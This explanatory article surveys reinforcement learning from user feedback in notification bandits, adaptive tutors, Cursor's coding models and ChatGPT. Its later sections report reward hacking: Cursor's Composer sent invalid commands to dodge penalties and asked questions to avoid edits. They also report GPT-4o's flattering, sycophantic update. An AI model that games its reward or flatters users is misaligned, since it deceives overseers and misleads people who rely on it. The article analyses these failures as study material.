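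$$s_a = \frac{\mu_a^+ - \mu_a^-}{\mu_a^-}$$

Here $\mu_a^+$ is the completion rate when the system sends template $a$, and $\mu_a^-$ is the rate when it could have sent $a$ but sent something else. The streak template scores (39 − 40)/40 = −0.025.

These two groups differ even when templates are chosen at random, because a learner with five available templates gets any one of them twice as often as a learner with ten. Importance weights, like those in YouTube's recommender, can correct for this. A subtler problem is that a template's score depends on which other templates are available, so a mediocre template compared only with bad ones can score higher than a good template compared with excellent ones.

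The estimates also need a lot of data, because the differences between templates are small. If 10 percent of reminders lead to a lesson, a template's completion rate estimated from a million reminders has a standard error of about 0.3 percent of that rate.

### How a template recovers

The agent subtracts a penalty from the score of any template the learner has already seen. If the learner last saw template $a$ $d$ days ago, its adjusted score is

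$$s_a^* = s_a - \gamma\, 2^{-d/h}$$

where $\gamma$ is the penalty immediately after use and $h$ is the number of days it takes to halve. A template the learner has never seen has no penalty. Duolingo took the shape of this curve from its model of how people forget words.

The agent then draws a template at random from those available, with probabilities

$$p_a = \frac{e^{s_a^*/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{s_b^*/\tau}}$$

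A lower temperature $\tau$ favors high scores more strongly, as in Hron and colleagues' model, and drawing at random keeps up exploration.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.02$, $h = 15$ days and $\tau = 0.005$. Template A is better than template B, but the learner saw A yesterday and last saw B 30 days ago.

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before penalty | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Days since last use | 1 | 30 |
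| Penalty | 0.0191 | 0.0050 |
| Adjusted score | 0.0109 | 0.0150 |
| Chance of selection | 31% | 69% |

Without the penalty, the agent would choose A 88 percent of the time. If the learner gets other templates in the meantime, A becomes the more likely choice again after eight more days.

The penalty in this formula depends only on a template's most recent use. A template that a learner has seen every day for a month, most recently yesterday, gets the same penalty as one the learner saw for the first time yesterday. The formula would need another term to account for habituation that builds over many repetitions.

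### What the tests found

Before building the agent, Duolingo analyzed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and confirmed that templates work better when they are new to a learner. The best template also varied with the language someone was studying. "Time for [language]" worked very well for people learning Chinese but usually wasn't the best choice for people learning English.

Yancey and Settles evaluated the method both offline and on live users. Because the old system chose templates at random, an analyst can use importance weights to estimate from its records how a different policy would have done. But the rest periods in those records come from the old system. A policy that used good templates more often would give them shorter rests, and reweighting individual reminders doesn't capture that.

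In the live test, daily active users rose by 0.5 percent and new-user retention by 2 percent over what Yancey and Settles call a strong baseline. Duolingo's random system was already hard to beat because each template had to do well in its own test before entering the pool. For an app with 50 million daily users, 0.5 percent would be 250,000 people, though Duolingo had fewer users at the time of the test. Duolingo also says that more learners completed lessons more often, but gives no figure.

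The larger effect on new users is plausible because they have not yet formed a habit. Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, found a similar pattern on another education platform, where most of the gains from personalized recommendations came in users' first weeks. They suggest that the supply of suitable content eventually limits the gains more than the quality of the algorithm does.

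The same limit applies to reminders. With the illustrative penalty above, a single template with a score of 0.030, sent every day, has an adjusted score of 0.011. Fifteen equally good templates used in turn would each rest for 15 days and have an adjusted score of 0.020. But if the other 14 had scores of only 0.020, the average adjusted score would be about 0.011, no better than sending the best template every day.

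### Planning around recovery

Duolingo's rule chooses a template based only on the effect of today's reminder, but using a template today also makes it less effective tomorrow. Suppose template A would bring 6 extra lessons per 1,000 reminders if sent today, or 10 if first sent tomorrow, while template B would bring 5 on either day. An agent that picks the best template each day would send A and then B, for 11 extra lessons over the two days. Sending B and then A would bring 15.

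This is why *Recovering Bandits* (2019) measures regret over several steps ahead instead of one step at a time. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) lets the expected reward be any function that does not fall as an action's idle time grows, so the designer need not assume a half-life. The journal version's solution is to schedule each action at its own fixed interval, such as one template every 9 days and another every 14. Templates available only on Mondays or during a streak would disrupt such a schedule.

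Rewards can also fall for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2020) distinguishes between a listener's boredom with repeated songs of one genre and content becoming outdated. Resting a template can help if learners are bored with it, but an outdated template needs to be replaced. Duolingo's writers periodically update the pool of templates.

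### Rewards that depend on a hidden state

A separate penalty for each template ignores the similarities between templates. If a learner is tired of being made to feel guilty, a new guilt-inducing message may fail even though its wording is fresh. Recent theory represents this with a hidden state that every action changes. In the model of Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, an action $u_t$ changes the hidden state $x_t$, and the reward depends on both:

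$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad r_t = u_t^\top C x_t + z_t$$

The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ are unknown, and $w_t$ and $z_t$ are noise. In a one-dimensional example without noise, let $u$ be 1 for a pleading reminder and −1 for a cheerful one, with $x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + u_t$ and $r_t = -u_t x_t$. After three pleading reminders, the state is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. A fourth pleading reminder then gives a reward of −2.44, while a cheerful one gives 2.44. In the long run, alternating tones gives a reward of about 0.56 a day, compared with −5 for always using the same tone.

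Hwang and colleagues' algorithm chooses actions in blocks. It assumes that the effects of old actions fade, so recent history is enough to predict the next reward approximately. The first actions in each block establish a known history, and the algorithm learns from the rewards that follow. It then picks the next block optimistically, favoring sequences of actions whose value is high or still uncertain.

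The block method's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025), which learns in one long phase and then follows a fixed plan, has regret that grows faster, as $T^{2/3}$. The block method also collected more reward in two synthetic problems, and its advantage was larger where past actions had longer-lasting effects. The proof assumes that the algorithm can find the best block exactly, which may be hard to compute. A learner who gets one reminder a day provides only 365 observations a year, so an app would have to pool data from many people.

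Other models with hidden states fit reminders less well. In *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs*, Hira, Boone and colleagues (2026) measure regret against the best policy that never switches actions. They identify a class of problems in which such a policy is optimal in the long run and show that not seeing the states then reduces performance only slightly. In the example with 15 equally good templates, a policy that never switches gets little more than half the benefit of rotation, so a learner could have low regret by this measure and still do much worse than rotation.

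*MARBLE* (2025) addresses whom to notify instead of what to send. Each simulated user has one of four engagement levels, and a hidden condition, which switches between two modes, affects all users. The algorithm learned to approximate the best policy, but the tests were simulations.

### When variety drives people away

Duolingo's old system already varied its templates, so the live test doesn't show how variety affects people. Kovacs and colleagues tested this with HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on sites such as Facebook, for example by showing a timer or hiding the news feed. HabitLab normally uses a bandit to choose these interventions, but the researchers chose them at random instead to isolate the effect of varying them.

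In the first experiment, 217 new users alternated between periods with one fixed intervention and periods of rotation, with a random intervention on each visit. Rotation reduced the estimated time on a site from 146 to 96 seconds a day, or 34 percent. But among users who started with rotation, 39 percent still had the extension after seven days, compared with 68 percent of those who started with a fixed intervention.

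Users uninstalling the tool could explain part of the improvement. Suppose that 50 of 100 users spend 60 seconds a day on a site and the other 50, whom the tool doesn't help, spend 230. The average is 145 seconds. If 40 of the people it doesn't help uninstall it, the average falls to about 88, even though nobody is spending less time on the site. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Comparing the same people under both conditions reduces the problem, but only for those who stay long enough to experience both.

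The experiment also found that fixed interventions became less effective over time. Each additional day with the same intervention raised time on the site by an estimated 25 percent. That estimate comes from just 124 observations, and the rate can't continue for long, since time on the site would grow almost fivefold in a week.

A short explanation greatly reduced the departures. In a later experiment with 93 people, HabitLab showed some users a message with each new intervention, explaining that it would show different ones over time. After a week, 79 percent of them remained, compared with 44 percent of those who got no message. A new sentence in a notification is less disruptive than a change to a web page, so Duolingo's templates may drive fewer people away, but the reward would not show it if people did leave for this reason.

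### What the reward leaves out

A completed lesson is a better proxy for learning than an opened app, but someone can rush through an easy lesson just to save a streak. The two-hour window can also credit a reminder that only changes when a lesson happens. If a reminder leads a learner to practice at noon instead of in the evening, the reward rises even though the learner completes no extra lessons. The live test's count of daily users guards against this error, since that learner would have been active that day either way.

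The reward includes no penalty when a learner turns off notifications. Suppose that, per 1,000 reminders, a pushy template brings 5 extra lessons but leads one more person to block notifications, and that future reminders would have prompted 20 lessons from that person. The template then leads to 15 fewer lessons overall, yet the agent favors it. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026), which reports a 14-day test on the Chinese video app Douyin, treats revoked notification permission as a direct sign of fatigue. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that a bandit could predict how likely each intervention is to make people leave.

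Rewarding the agent for keeping users would create a different problem. The HabitLab interventions for Facebook that lost the fewest users were also among the least effective. In a follow-up, *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021), users chose weaker interventions over time while expecting to return to stricter ones soon. An agent that learned from those choices would help users put off that return.

*How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, an IEEE Spectrum article by Duolingo researchers, says the company often had to trade off learning against engagement in its lessons. When the researchers tested their exercise-selection system, both engagement and learning improved, with learning measured by progress to harder material. The main results for the reminder agent cover only use and retention.

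User complaints might reveal problems that these measures miss, but a former employee's essay, *Lessons From The Green Owl*, says that Duolingo follows its metrics when online comments conflict with them. The essay gives the example of a 2022 lesson redesign that drew fierce criticism.

### Fewer reminders, more users

Duolingo has released the data on its 200 million reminders for other researchers. IEEE Spectrum reports that the app now chooses a reminder's wording based on what has worked for the individual learner and what the learner has recently achieved, with some novelty added. Neowin's *Duolingo is now mixing A/B testing and copy testing* describes Expurrimenter, a tool the company also uses to test wording as part of translation.

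Some of the largest reported gains have come from sending fewer notifications. On a personal website, Hansen (2025), a former engineering lead for Duolingo's notifications, describes two experiments. One delayed non-urgent notifications to keep them at least 30 minutes apart, which substantially increased daily users and reduced the total number of notifications. The other dropped certain notifications once a learner had extended a streak that day. This cut more than 11 million notifications a day and, by Hansen's account, added a record number of daily users for a single experiment.

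Hansen does not say how large either increase was or how long it lasted. But the 2020 agent could not have discovered these improvements, because it had to send a reminder and could only choose which one.

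## Choosing lessons and exercises for students

After a practice reminder gets a student to open the app, a tutoring program chooses what the student does next, such as watching a video, trying a harder problem or reading a hint. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is an estimate of what the student knows, the action is the next exercise or hint, and the reward is the student's performance on a later test.

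### Estimating what a student knows

A program cannot observe knowledge directly, because students sometimes guess the right answer or slip on a skill they have mastered. *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a widely used student model, treats each skill as either learned or not learned and keeps a probability $p$ that the student has learned it. If $s$ is the chance of a slip and $g$ the chance of a lucky guess, a correct answer changes this probability to

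$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)\,g}$$

The model then allows for a chance $\ell$ that the exercise itself taught the skill, which gives a new estimate of $p' + (1-p')\,\ell$.

Suppose $p$ = 0.4, $s$ = 0.1, $g$ = 0.2 and $\ell$ = 0.15. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.79, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.22. Two correct answers in a row raise it to 0.952, just above 0.95, a common threshold for moving on to another skill.

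Learning changes how students respond to the same exercise. If 40 percent of a class know the skill, 48 percent will answer correctly the first time. When the class repeats the exercise, 54 percent will, because some students learned from the first attempt. An agent whose state omits what students know would model this as the exercise becoming easier.

New cohorts and curricula change the problem again. If 80 percent of next year's students arrive knowing the skill, one correct answer should be enough to pass the threshold, but a program that still starts with a probability of 0.4 will make them all do a second exercise.

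### Six decades of experiments

Richard Smallwood tested a policy of this kind on students in a 1962 dissertation, and that work helped prompt the mathematical theory of decisions with a hidden state. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2019) reviewed the experiments since then that compared a policy based on student data with another way of ordering the material. They counted 41 experiments, although their categories add up to 40:

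| Result | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Learned policy significantly better than every alternative | 21 |
| Significantly better only for lower-performing students | 4 |
| Better than some alternatives but not all | 4 |
| No significant difference | 10 |
| An alternative significantly better | 1 |

Learned policies did best with flashcards, where they beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments. Each word is nearly independent of the others, and psychologists have good models of forgetting. In 1972 Richard Atkinson taught German vocabulary with a model in which a word could be unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. The resulting policy did 108 percent better than random order, and letting students choose their own words did 53 percent better than random order.

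Policies that chose between types of activity, such as worked examples and practice problems, beat the alternatives in four of ten experiments and helped only lower performers in another four. No policy for ordering connected topics, such as the parts of a fractions course, beat every alternative. In classrooms, only three of 15 experiments found a significant overall benefit, and four found one for lower performers.

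Many experiments compared the learned policy with weak alternatives. Of the experiments that found a benefit, 71 percent used only random order or other learned policies with no record of success as alternatives, versus 35 percent of those that found none. Some researchers designed a policy to teach badly so they could test whether order mattered at all. Better results than that policy's don't show that the learned policy improves on a good teacher's lesson plan. Random order isn't always a weak alternative, however. With flashcards, it spaces out repetitions of the same word, which helps memory.

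### When the student model is wrong

Before trying a policy on students, researchers usually test it on simulated ones, and the result can depend entirely on the student model. Suppose a student has time for six vocabulary exercises before a test next week, and knows a word with probability 0.6 after one exercise on it and 0.84 after two. If the model assumes that students never forget, practicing six words once each is better than practicing three words twice each, because the student remembers 3.6 words on average at the test instead of 2.52. If the model assumes that students remember a word next week with probability 0.2 after one exercise and 0.7 after two, practicing three words twice is better, with an average of 2.1 words instead of 1.2.

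| Policy | Words known next week, no forgetting | Words known next week, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Six words, once each | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Two words twice and two words once | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Three words, twice each | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The policy that looks best under one model is the worst under the other. Records from a single practice session can't show which model is right, because both predict the same answers during that session.

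Doroudi and colleagues recommend testing each policy on several plausible student models fitted to past data. In the example, practicing three words twice is the safest choice because its worst result (2.1 words) is better than that of either alternative. Several reviewed experiments that found no benefit had relied on a single model, which overestimated how well the policy would do.

Testing a policy on several models can still fail if the models all share a mistake. The reviewers designed a policy for a fractions tutor that did well under several models, but it made no significant difference with real students. The new students differed from those in the earlier data, and the problems came in a different order.

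Importance weights avoid the need for a student model but, as in YouTube's recommender, their variance grows quickly over a long series of choices.

### Scheduling a short algebra course

*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (Bassen, Balaji and colleagues, 2020) tested an agent that learned during the course. The course taught linear algebra to Amazon employees in 90 minutes or less, using up to 12 activities, such as videos and worked examples. Students took the same six-question test before and after the lessons. The agent's state consisted of the student's answers to the first test, the activities completed so far and the scores on them.

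After a student finished, the total reward came to

$$1 + \sum_{p=1}^{6} \max(0,\ o_p - e_p) - 0.2\,H$$

where $e_p$ and $o_p$ are 1 if the student answered question $p$ correctly before and after the course, and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the number of activities. A student who learned to solve three more questions in five activities earned the agent a reward of 3, and one who needed all 12 earned it 1.6. The formula ignores questions that a student got right at first and wrong later, so a student who gained two questions and lost two would count as having improved by two.

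Bassen and colleagues used PPO, which was also used for the Nashville speed limits. In their simulations, PPO improved after hundreds of steps, whereas Q-learning took tens of thousands. They randomly assigned 95 percent of students to the agent, 2.5 percent to a fixed order of all 12 activities and 2.5 percent to a version where students chose for themselves.

Students taught by the agent completed fewer activities than those with the fixed order but improved significantly more. Their test gains were similar to those of students who chose for themselves, but significantly more of the agent's students finished the course. The self-directed group's gains may be overstated, because its less motivated students may have left before the second test. Dropout did not differ significantly between the agent's students and those with the fixed order.

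Training the agent during the trial cut the average number of activities from about ten to about four without changing students' test gains. Early students already gained more than students in the fixed course, even though the agent had learned little by then, so the advantage may come more from the flexible format than from the learned policy.

The agent assigned fewer activities to students who scored higher on the first test, about 0.6 fewer for each extra correct answer. Some students liked skipping what they knew, but others complained that they got too little. The second test came right after the lessons, so the trial did not measure how much students remembered later.

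### A mathematics guide for children

Ruan, Brunskill and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, built a program that teaches children in grades 3 to 5 about volume. The children work out whether a boat can carry a box of chocolates and can send messages to a monster guide. The agent chooses one of four kinds of reply: a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley face. Its reward depends on test gains, with small adjustments for the number of hints and for replies the child marks as helpful, and a penalty if the child quits.

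In the first study, the agent updated its policy after every ten children. In the second, the agent used a fixed policy, based on the average of the earlier policies, to teach a new group from more varied backgrounds. The control groups had the same mathematics task but no story, guide or hints.

| | First study, control | First study, guide | Second study, control | Second study, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
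| Children analyzed | 68 | 258 | 18 | 17 |
| Average score before, out of 8 | 5.46 | 4.87 | 4.06 | 3.41 |
| Average score after | 5.89 | 5.72 | 3.83 | 4.12 |
| Finished the task | 92.6% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |

Children with the guide improved by 0.40 points more than the control group in the first study, or about 0.22 standard deviations of the change in score, and by 0.92 points more in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Children who started with 0 to 2 points gained the most from the guide, improving by 2.02 points in the first study and 2.29 in the second, but the second figure comes from seven children. Their advantage over the control group was significant only in the second study, before correction for multiple comparisons.

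The design can't show that reinforcement learning caused any benefit, because a guide that chose its replies at random might have worked as well. Children with the guide also spent about 39 minutes on the task, while those in the control group spent 10. Ruan and colleagues doubt that time explains the result, since children at every level spent longer but only the weakest seemed to benefit. However, the weakest children had the most to learn, so the extra time may have helped them most.

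The policy had not settled after 28 updates. Ruan and colleagues added new ways of recruiting children during the study, so the mix of abilities kept shifting. With only ten children per update, a policy could appear to get worse because the latest group already knew the material.

### Shifting students to the apparent winner

Both trials gave most students the new system. This seems kind if the system works, but it makes the comparison less precise. If a share $q$ of students gets one version and the rest get another, the trial needs about

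$$\frac{1}{4q(1-q)}$$

times as many students as an even split to measure the difference equally well. The factor is 1.6 for an 80–20 split, 2.8 for 90–10 and 5.3 for 95–5. In the algebra trial, 1,830 people enrolled in the agent's version and 91 in the fixed course. An even split of about 350 people would have compared the two just as precisely. Bassen and colleagues also had too few people in the control groups to compare students with particular starting scores.

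An adaptive experiment first splits students evenly between versions of a lesson, then gives more of them the version that seems to be working better, usually with a bandit algorithm. Suppose 1,000 students take part, and the better of two versions raises the pass rate from 50 to 60 percent. An even split leads to 50 fewer passes than giving everyone the better version, while a 90–10 split in its favor leads to only 10 fewer. But the 90–10 split also makes the school less likely to recognize the better version, because the difference in pass rates is only 1.9 standard errors, compared with 3.2 for the even split. If the school then gives the worse version to 10,000 later students, 1,000 more will fail.

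Moving students early can also bias the results. Suppose two versions both have a true pass rate of 60 percent. In the first 20 students, seven of ten pass with version A and five of ten with version B. If the next 180 all get A, its measured rate will fall to about 60 percent, but B's will stay at 50 because there are no further data to correct its unlucky start.

Changing cohorts make this worse. Suppose 80 percent of September's students and 50 percent of October's would pass with either version. The program gives each version to 50 students in September. In October it gives A to 90 students and B to 10. Over both months, 61 percent pass with A and 75 percent with B, but B looks better only because most of its students came in September. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing the versions within each month, and the program can keep enough students in each group for that comparison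 by setting a minimum share for every version.

Tests outside schools avoid some of these problems, but their participants may behave differently from students in school. In *Bandit algorithms to personalize educational chatbots*, Cai, Grossman and colleagues (2021) evaluated a chatbot that teaches arithmetic sequences. Their participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay.

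### Language-model tutors

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent trial, which took place in ten Taipei high schools in 2025. The trial combined a five-month Python course with a language-model chatbot that answered students' questions. The researchers instructed the chatbot not to give away answers too readily, but did not train it by reinforcement learning. A separate algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem.

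The algorithm describes a student by three numbers: initial performance, the highest level the student could reach, and learning speed. Beginners rarely write working code on the first try, so a record of right and wrong answers would be a poor measure of their progress. A language model therefore judges which edits to the code were serious attempts and whether the student used the chatbot to understand the problem or just to get the answer. After each problem, the algorithm updates the probabilities of many possible combinations of the three numbers. It then simulates different sequences of problem difficulty and assigns the first problem from the best one.

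On simulated students, this method earned an average reward of 0.942, compared with 0.578 for a fixed order and 0.499 for a random one. Removing the language model's judgments from the starting estimates lowered the reward only to 0.935, and an algorithm that planned just one step ahead earned 0.931. These tests measure how well the method works if students learn as the model assumes.

In the trial with real students, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned half to the algorithm and half to a fixed order from easy to hard. The fixed order is common practice and a stronger comparison than random order. Both groups had the same lessons and chatbot. The students assigned to the algorithm later scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an in-person written exam taken without AI (95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28).

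The researchers equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, using estimates that students in strong school systems gain 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year. Those estimates come from other tests and may not apply to a first Python course.

Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008). Gains were also larger in less selective schools. Students whose problems were chosen by the algorithm completed nearly the same number as the comparison group, but spent more time and made more attempts. This fits the researchers' view that well-chosen problems kept students engaged, but they did not randomly assign engagement, so they cannot be sure it caused the gain.

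The analysis included 770 of the 1,047 participants. It excluded students who dropped out, students the researchers suspected of cheating, and some whose program was not comparable. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. The Hechinger Report adds that all the students had volunteered, so less willing students might respond differently. Because the trial tested the algorithm as a whole, it can't show how much the language model's judgments contributed.

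Reinforcement learning can also train a chatbot's replies directly, but this takes many more practice conversations than a school could supply, so developers can use a second language model to play the student. If the reward is whether this simulated student solves the problem, the chatbot can earn it by revealing the answer. Even testing the simulated student on a new problem measures how a language model uses an explanation, whereas a child may get bored, misread it or give up.

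### Teachers and classmates

A tutoring program often shares its students with a teacher. If the teacher starts helping a different group, an exercise can seem to have become harder.

The teacher's time is also limited. Suppose 30 percent of students can solve a hard exercise alone, and the teacher has time to help ten students. If the program gives the exercise to ten students, seven will get stuck and the teacher can help them all. If it gives it to 30 students, 21 will get stuck and the teacher can help only ten of them, so 19 of the 30 will succeed. A policy that treats each student separately doesn't account for this, much as Lyft's value function doesn't account for too many drivers arriving at the airport.

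Directing the teacher's attention may be as useful as choosing the right exercise. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao et al., 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which combined human and AI tutoring helped lower-performing students more than their classmates. It also cites work in which sending teachers to struggling students raised learning across the whole group. A program could alert the teacher when a student keeps failing at a skill, instead of assigning another exercise.

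Classmates also affect the results by sharing hints and answers, so a student's correct answer may reflect a friend's knowledge. In Taipei, students in the same school could be in different groups, and studying together could have reduced the measured difference between the groups.

### Easy success and lasting learning

Rewarding an agent for students' correct answers gives it immediate feedback but can lead it to choose exercises that teach little. Suppose students get an easy exercise right 95 percent of the time, but it teaches a new skill to only 2 in 100. They get a hard exercise right 50 percent of the time before mastering the skill and 90 percent afterward, and it teaches the skill to 20 in 100. An agent rewarded for correct answers will always choose the easy exercise. Planning ahead doesn't help, because even students who have mastered the skill do better on the easy exercise.

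Outside formal courses, the proxy can be weaker still. In *TrueReason*, Bulathwela, Van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that combines a language model with a reinforcement learning recommender for educational videos. They argue that informal learning systems should infer knowledge from signals such as clicks and viewing time, because frequent questions would annoy learners. But a learner may keep watching a video because it is entertaining, or replay it because it is confusing.

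Test scores are a better reward, but the timing of the test matters. In the vocabulary example, a same-day test would favor practicing six words once, even if students forget most of them within a week. The algebra and volume programs both took their rewards from tests given right after the lesson, so neither agent was rewarded for how much students remembered later.

A delayed exam measures more closely what schools want, but it gives the agent only one result per student, months after most of its decisions. By then, the next cohort may have started. Chung and colleagues instead had their algorithm plan with a reward based on estimated progress, and used the final exam only to check whether students had learned more.

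## Code suggestions and chat assistants trained on users' reactions

A code editor can record within seconds whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, whereas a tutoring program may wait months for an exam result. The editor's fast, plentiful feedback makes it practical to train a model on live use. Companies have also trained chat assistants on thumbs-up ratings and emoji reactions, which show whether a reply pleased someone but not whether it was true or good for them.

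### Cursor Tab and the value of showing nothing

Cursor is a code editor built around language models. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit after each keystroke or cursor movement, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

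A competing tool, GitHub Copilot, had a separate filter for this in 2022. Jain cites an outside analysis which found that the filter scored each request on 11 features, such as the programming language, and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to hold back. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

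$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10 percent chance earns −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Designers can move the threshold for showing a suggestion by changing the rewards. Rewards of 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection would set it at 50 percent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

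Cursor reports that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 old suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49. The benefit is therefore mainly fewer interruptions. Cursor does not explain how it made the comparison.

Acceptance is still a proxy for useful code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that focusing on acceptance rates could favor many short, simple suggestions, so the company also began optimizing for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. For a related feature that suggests the next edit, GitHub used reinforcement learning with a grader designed by its engineers rather than users' live reactions.

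### Why Tab needs fresh data

Tab learns with a policy gradient, like YouTube's REINFORCE recommender, so its updates are correct only if the current policy made the suggestions. Suppose the model can suggest either a loop or a function call, and programmers accept each half the time, so both earn an average reward of 0.25. If the current policy suggests them equally often, its own data push both probabilities up equally on average, so the pushes cancel and the policy stays the same. If the data come from an older version that suggested the loop 90 percent of the time, the loop gets nine pushes for every one the function call gets, and its probability rises even though it is no better.

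YouTube corrected for old data with importance weights. Cursor instead releases each new version to users and trains on their reactions to it. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Behdin and colleagues point out that this need for fresh data comes from the learning method, not from changes in the environment. But frequent updates also help Tab cope with unfamiliar code, which they consider the main source of change for Tab. They describe the objective as a single-step reward, which makes the problem close to a contextual bandit. An accepted suggestion keeps its reward even if the programmer later finds a bug in it.

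### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. By March 2026, Cursor was therefore training Composer on live use and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

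Training also exposed two faults in the reward. Composer uses tools by sending commands in a set format, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command, which has much the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a task has a 30 percent chance of success. A valid attempt then earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than the zero for an invalid command. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

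The second fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made further questions a bad choice, so the share of replies with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab also receives a reward of zero when it shows nothing, but in that case the zero is deliberate.

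Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are less likely to succeed in live use, because real users object to them, whereas in a simulation they simply raise the model's score. Cursor did find unexpected reward hacking when it trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of synthetic tasks. However, the argument assumes that users notice the fault and dislike it. Programmers often find out quickly that code doesn't work, but a person who asks a chatbot to confirm a mistaken belief may give the highest rating to an answer that wrongly agrees.

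### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call excessive agreement with users *sycophancy*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

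A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.8 on predicted ratings. If ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.64. At 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.68 to 0.60.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a general condition under which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy. This happens when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-reward answers. For example, if 30 of 100 answers are sycophantic but 12 of the 20 highest-reward answers are, training towards those 20 moves the share of sycophantic answers from 30 percent towards 60 percent.

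OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive user data, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattery highly, both the reward and the test will favor it.

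The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that a version called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that management approved it even though the team responsible for the model's tone had found it sycophantic. OpenAI, however, says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavior problems could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes.

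The harm from this update is hard to isolate. The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to the hospital and three died. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in March OpenAI's leaders had already begun receiving puzzling emails about intense conversations, and The Decoder says the restored version was also sycophantic.

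### Manipulation learned from simulated users

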